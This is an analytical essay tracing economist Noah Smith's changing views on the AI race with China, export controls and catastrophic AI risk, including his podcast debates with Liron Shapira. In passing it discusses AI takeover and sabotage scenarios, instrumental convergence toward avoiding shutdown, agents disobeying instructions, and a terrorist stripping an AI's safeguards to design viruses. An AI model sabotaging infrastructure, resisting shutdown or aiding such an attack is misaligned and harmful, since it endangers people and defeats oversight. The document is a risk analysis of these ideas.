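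Efficient models also raise doubts about whether a lead in compute is worth much. Huang told Patel that China could simply connect more of its older chips. Smith asked why, in that case, American companies pay such high prices for Nvidia's chips, and why China would need them at all. He is right that better chips must be worth something. Scott Alexander reaches a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which is about the policy in general and not about Smith. He finds no strong evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently. Distillation is a bigger problem for Smith's argument, because it lets a company with fewer chips benefit from training that someone else paid for.

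### Safety and the race

Smith used DeepSeek to argue that laws meant to slow AI down for safety's sake were "doomed". He had in mind Joe Biden's executive order, which required companies to test advanced models and report the results, and a vetoed California bill that would have made them liable for disasters. Because such rules bind only American companies, he thought they would hand the technology to the Chinese Communist Party. Instead, he wanted the government to pay for safety research and for monitoring whether AI systems do what people want.

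Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's estimates that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model and that the United States has about ten times China's compute. Smith quotes figures that give the United States a 21-fold advantage, which a 2 per cent increase in costs would reduce to about 20.6-fold. Liability for a disaster might cost far more, but Smith gives no estimate. The tight limit on data centres' electricity that Smith proposes to protect jobs would probably slow American AI much more than a reporting rule, and it would also leave China unrestricted. His objection to safety laws therefore applies more strongly to this limit, unless China accepts a similar one.

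In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander questions whether anyone needs to win the AI race. He argues that it has a finish line only if AI suddenly improves itself beyond all rivals, and that people who expect this should worry about losing control of it. Smith doesn't expect it. In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, he called an immediate cyberwar over superintelligence "pure science fiction" and pointed out that the United States had the atom bomb for four years before the Soviet Union and did not use that time to destroy its rival. He wants a lead that deters China for some years, which would be useful even if the race has no finish line. A later Brookings commentary defends looser chip rules on the ground that progress towards superintelligence has stalled. This doesn't weaken Smith's case, because AI has kept improving and his argument doesn't require superintelligence.

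It doesn't address the worry that companies and governments in a hurry will take fewer precautions. Smith came to share that worry in 2026, when he feared that competition would push people out of overseeing biology laboratories. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rise of Chinese AI is a reason to collaborate now. Smith also hopes for friendship with China, but only after a period of deterrence.

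### Chip rules and the model gap in 2026

American policy has moved away from Smith's position on chips but remains in line with it on chipmaking equipment. Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who supported the H200 decision, wrote that it had effectively undone Biden's chip controls. By Smith's account, as of late April 2026 Trump had loosened the rules significantly, but they still kept the best AI chips from China. Smith also said that hardly anyone in Washington was arguing openly for selling EUV machines to China.

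In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) suggests judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. Smith's case is strongest on chipmaking, where the Institute for Progress expected China to produce only 1 or 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

The American lead in AI models seems much smaller than the lead in chips. That fits Smith's January 2025 view that companies can't keep rivals out of this business for long better than his later hope that a lead in AI will hold off a war for five or ten years. In 2026 a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans* took a US government finding that DeepSeek's fourth version trailed the best American models as a sign that the controls were working better, and they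 may well be. The Trump administration has since accused China of reverse-engineering American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

A shortage of chips may limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers. Smith suggested that Chinese chips might end up suited only to the home market. A Noahpinion reader replied that Huawei was already building a market abroad, and had trained 50,000 engineers in Malaysia and 27,000 in Egypt. Xi has since announced a plan for China to become the world's leading supplier of AI, which will take far more chips than training a few good models.

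## From doubting that AI could end humanity to fearing catastrophe

Smith's arguments about jobs and China both assume that people survive AI and stay in charge of it. He first defended that assumption in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (March 2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Some people in and around the tech industry had taken the new chatbots as a sign that humanity would soon be wiped out. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone.

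### Why a chatbot couldn't do it

Smith began by arguing that LLMs are not AGI. When a stranger talks intelligently, we assume they can also plan, learn and tell fact from fiction, because those abilities come together in people, though not in software. Smith compared LLMs to the old gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where everyone assumes there is an arm. The LLMs of early 2023 talked well but couldn't do physics or play Go, so engineers had to build different programs for those tasks. They also ran only when somebody typed something, and they produced only text.

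He then listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, biological weapons, some other catastrophe such as an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots, and environmental disaster. He couldn't see how a system that only talks would cause any of them. Nobody sensible would let a chatbot decide whether to launch missiles, and robots don't act on paragraphs of text. A chatbot might explain to a terrorist how to make a weapon, but it would be repeating published material that a search engine could also find.

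The remaining possibility was that an AI might talk people into destroying themselves. Smith granted this, but he argued that cults and despots already do it, and that if our safeguards can't withstand them, we were doomed anyway. He added that the AI would have to ask for something fatal almost immediately, because if it started with less harmful bad advice, people would hear about it and be on their guard. His argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because safeguards that hold against a handful of maniacs may not hold against many more of them, or against better-informed ones.

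Smith's claim about robots was out of date when he made it. A reader of Noahpinion pointed out that Google had published a paper that same week on PaLM-E, a language model that can guide a robot. Other readers complained that he was attacking a view hardly anyone held. They wrote that few people feared the chatbots of 2023, and that the worry was about how fast the field was moving and where LLMs might lead.

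Smith replied that LLMs differ in kind from AGI. He argued that people who call them a step towards AGI assume that intelligence lies on a single line and LLMs just haven't got very far along it. This answers the complaint, because if LLMs don't lead to AGI, their progress is no cause for alarm. But he had also written that engineers might one day make an AGI by joining many specialised programs together. One reader pointed out that an LLM could well be one of those programs, which would make it a step towards AGI.

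### Whether a superintelligence would want to

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, published on 15 December 2025, Smith compared people wondering what superintelligence might do to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. He accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build it. Smith thought people could make the same case against synthetic biology or social media. He added that even universal literacy and low child mortality may have condemned humanity to dwindle away, and that if our ancestors had been that afraid of farming, we would still be hunter-gatherers. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he treated AI as a risk worth taking to avoid stagnation, because new ideas had been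 getting harder to find.

This is a good argument against banning everything that might conceivably be fatal, but it is a poor answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think death is the likely result. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on the odds, and our ancestors had no reason to think that farming would probably kill them all.

Smith thought the odds were good because he expected a superintelligence to be peaceful. He argued that an AI capable of controlling the physical world would be smart enough to see that coexistence is a better long-term strategy than genocide. His evidence was that smarter people and richer societies tend to be less violent.

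He defended this view against Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast about AI catastrophe, *Doom Debates*, in an episode published on 5 January 2026. They discussed instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They also discussed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a smarter AI isn't necessarily kinder. Smith thought that an AI nobody had designed to be good might make itself good, or at least harmless, but Shapira disagreed.

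The inference from people to AI is weak. Rich countries mostly keep the peace with neighbours that can fight back and that make things they want to buy. A superintelligence that ran its own mines, chip factories and robots might have little to fear from people and little to gain by trading with them. The record is also much worse where one side is far stronger. Smith compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilisation, and the settlers came from richer societies. He pictures a good outcome as a kinder version of how the United States treats Native Americans today.

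In a second debate with Shapira, in March 2026, Smith argued that new technologies tend to do their worst damage early. Industry made the Second World War possible and poisoned rivers before people learned to restrain it. Shapira doubted that superintelligence would follow that pattern. Smith agreed that nobody is an expert on things that have never happened, but thought history was a better guide than thought experiments. Even if he is right, the weaker party in his pattern gets protection only after heavy losses. This makes the 0.1 per cent chance of extinction that Smith gave in the first debate look far too confident for a question he had called unknowable, though it does not show that a superintelligence would be hostile.

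### What coding agents changed

On 13 February 2026, the day after his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. He wrote that a tiger would have killed him, and that with AI everyone would from now on be "sleeping next to a tiger." When readers asked why he was so gloomy, he replied a few days later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had partly been in a bad mood because the rabbit was ill. He had always expected something more intelligent to replace humanity eventually, and he hoped it would look after people, as the AIs do in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. But he had also become much more worried about AI killing people.

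He now thought he had been right about chatbots in 2023 but wrong about LLMs, because a chatbot is only one way to use an LLM. Computer code is also a language, and it is easier to learn because a computer can check whether a program works. An AI agent that writes and runs code can act as well as talk. People had begun to "vibe-code", describing the software they want and leaving the AI to write it. Smith called his failure to foresee this "a big miss". LLMs were already drafting code when he and roon wrote about them in late 2022, but he hadn't seen what that would lead to.

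In his defence, Smith pointed out that Yudkowsky's own 2022 scenario also relied on an AI persuading people to make something deadly. But Yudkowsky's AI did this by going online, emailing a laboratory and bribing someone. Smith had quoted a similar story in 2023 and replied that LLMs couldn't do most of it, so Yudkowsky had the better idea of what AI systems might come to do.

For now, Smith worries least about a robot uprising. An AI would need control of mining, chipmaking and robot factories before it could do without people, and robots are still fairly crude. He worries more about farm software. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines depend on code that AI will soon write. If an AI sabotaged that code, people would begin to starve within weeks, and there might be too few programmers left to repair it. He cited an experiment by Anthropic in which developers who learned a new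 tool with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. A Noahpinion reader replied that people still learn arithmetic despite having calculators. Smith does not put this danger first because several companies make AI, so people could probably get another system to fix the tractors.

Smith puts bioterrorism first. In the February essay, a terrorist removes the safeguards from a powerful AI and has it design a hundred viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. In the March debate, the attacker is an angry teenager whose agents set up a front company and order the viruses from a lab. The advice Smith got from GPT-5.2 was to keep people involved in biology research, but he doubts that competing labs, including those in China, will do so.

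### How plausible the virus is

As evidence that AI could help, Smith quoted a report on a test of how well people and AI models solve practical problems in virology labs. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. The model's score is impressive, but answering questions about an experiment is very different from carrying it out.

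In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on computers and thinks Smith's supervirus is virtually impossible. Wilke argues that a virus's deadliness trades off against how easily it spreads, and that nobody has done the basic research needed to overcome this. He sees no reason to think AI could skip that research. For at least the next few decades, he isn't worried about an AI-designed attack killing millions. He also doubts that one could do more damage than COVID, which spread so widely partly because many people had mild infections and ignored them.

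Wilke knows far more about this than Smith does, and his objection is strong against the details of Smith's story, in which each virus is ten times as contagious as COVID and kills 90 per cent of the people it infects. It is less convincing as a limit on how bad a pandemic could be, because Smith's historical examples, the Black Death and smallpox among Native Americans, killed a far larger share of the population than COVID did.

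"A few decades" is also a long time to be confident about. Jha, interviewed in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), agrees that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon, but asks how likely it is that none of the many people working on these things will succeed within five years. His question covers any biological weapon, though, and most of those would not threaten civilisation.

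The risk depends heavily on who gets AI's help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the average American mass shooter is a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. AI would have to do nearly everything for him, as it does for Smith's teenager. A Noahpinion reader thought this was the danger, because hardly anyone today has the knowledge and equipment to end humanity and also wants to do it. Another reader replied that many things have to go right for a virus to spread, and that its maker would have to solve most of the problems in a real laboratory. Far more people, meanwhile, would be using AI to develop vaccines and treatments.

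### From 1 per cent to 10

In the March debate, Smith estimated his P(doom), the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, at about 10 per cent. He agreed that this was "ten X higher" than before, but whether it was depends on which outcomes he was counting.

| Outcome | Estimate for late 2025 | Estimate in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | no separate figure |
| Collapse of civilisation | about 1% | no separate figure |
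| Either | about 1% | about 10% |

Looking back, Smith thought he would have put the chance of collapse at 1 per cent, so his new figure of 10 per cent is a tenfold increase. It is a hundred times his 0.1 per cent for extinction, but it also includes disasters that leave survivors. Smith didn't know whether the survivors could rebuild, and wouldn't endorse Shapira's suggestion of 5 per cent for a collapse with no recovery. His estimate for superintelligence had barely moved, so roughly nine of the ten percentage points come from the misuse of agents.

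To reach 10 per cent, he first asked several of the best AI models for estimates, which started at about 1.5 per cent, and kept raising new dangers until he had "badgered" them up to 10. Their estimates didn't go much higher. He then looked at a 2023 survey of AI forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10 per cent, and decided that we had "better act as if the ten percenters are right."

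Neither step supports the figure very well. Smith describes pushing the models only upwards, so their final answer may reflect his persistence more than the risk. Acting as if the more worried forecasters are right isn't a way of estimating the risk, though it may be sensible caution. If the two clusters were the same size, their average would be about 5 per cent. He also relied on forecasters for his low estimate of the danger from superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, complains that so-called superforecasters don't take superintelligence seriously, which would make their low numbers less informative.

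Smith told Shapira that if someone had described today's agents to him a year earlier, he would have said about 10 per cent. He already knew then that a virus was the most likely way to kill most people, but he had since changed his mind about what kind of AI people would be able to use.

### Chatbot, genie, god

Smith now expects AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie and then into a god. The genie is immensely capable and can work unsupervised for long periods, but it has no lasting aims of its own and does what it is told. The god has a will and stable goals. He used to assume that agents would disobey as they became more powerful, which would either stop an attacker or alert everyone else. Instead they stayed obedient. He thinks "a genie is more dangerous than a god", because some people giving the orders want to do harm.

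This usefully corrects the idea that only an AI with plans of its own is dangerous, and it doesn't depend on anyone building AGI. Terrorists aren't the only people who could misuse an obedient AI. Readers of the February essay pointed out that it could also help a dictator or the head of an AI company seize power. But Smith's view that the genie is more dangerous than the god still relies on his belief that a superintelligence would be peaceful.

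It also leads him to conclude that reports of agents straying from their instructions should make us less worried. An agent that doesn't always obey might refuse a terrible order, and he compares it to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing a nuclear retaliation. But unreliable agents also make the doom scenario he ranks second more likely, in which an agent misunderstands an instruction and makes the virus by accident.

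### The quarrel over Yudkowsky

The March debate grew heated when Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved credit for having seen agents coming. Smith said Yudkowsky had made catastrophe more likely, because he and his followers had talked so much about superintelligence that it was now harder to interest policymakers in any AI danger. Smith reported that officials in Washington first ask him, "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?" He thought this would be a problem even if Yudkowsky were completely right, because governments never take drastic action against something that has never happened. He advised Shapira to decide which policies he wanted and then work backwards to what would persuade officials to adopt them. He suggested starting with the risk of bioterrorism using today's agents, and moving on to superintelligence only if that worked.

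Shapira, who puts his own P(doom) at about 50 per cent, conceded part of this. If a man-made virus is the main danger, he said, it is a shame that people talk so much about superintelligence. But he thinks superintelligence is the main danger, and he didn't see how to get good policy while nearly everyone underestimates it. He added that some people in Washington support Yudkowsky's message, though not all will say so publicly. The two men agreed that a risk of either 10 or 50 per cent justifies much stronger action.

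Zvi gives a fuller answer to this kind of advice, though he doesn't mention Smith. He was responding to the suggestion that people worried about extinction should have talked about AI's social and economic harms instead. He thinks this would produce policies aimed at the wrong problem, and that people caught being insincere about small dangers won't be believed about large ones. The second objection applies less to Smith, who sincerely fears bioterrorism. The first is harder to dismiss, since better security at biology labs would do little to control a superintelligence. A pause in AI development might help with both dangers, but Smith said he didn't know whether it was the right policy.

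Smith is probably right that officials find a virus easier to imagine than a machine god, but he exaggerates when he says governments never act in advance. In 1967 they agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had put one there. He also called Yudkowsky and Shapira's record on AI safety policy "nil", though campaigners as a whole have done a little better. Zvi considers two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, marginally helpful but badly watered down. Persuading the public may also take more than Smith's 10 per cent. Zvi cites a survey in which people put the chance of human extinction this century at about 5 per cent and wanted much more spent on preventing it, but said the risk would have to reach 30 per cent to become the highest priority.

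### Whether small disasters lead to protection

Smith hopes that a small disaster will come before a big one. He told Shapira that the American authorities began watching fertiliser sales closely only after Timothy McVeigh's bombing, although anyone could have worked out the danger beforehand.

An incident that Zvi reported in February 2026 gives this some support. Sammy Azdoufal used Claude to work out how to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller, and accidentally gained control of 7,000 vacuums. The accident was harmless, and the flaw was fixed two days after he reported it. But this fixed only one flaw in one company's product, and Zvi wondered how many others like it there were.

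A shooting in British Columbia is closer to what Smith fears, because the attacker wanted to kill. OpenAI's system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT messages, and a dozen employees discussed them, but the company did not alert the authorities. According to Zvi, nothing indicates that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, and the police already knew of the threat from other sources. He expected public pressure to make AI companies report more of their users. That would fit Smith's theory that institutions act after people have died. But the earlier warning did not prevent the attack, even though it reached people who could have acted on it.

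With viruses, the world has already had a warning much larger than McVeigh's bomb, since COVID killed millions of people. Zvi complains that we still aren't taking even basic precautions such as far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air.
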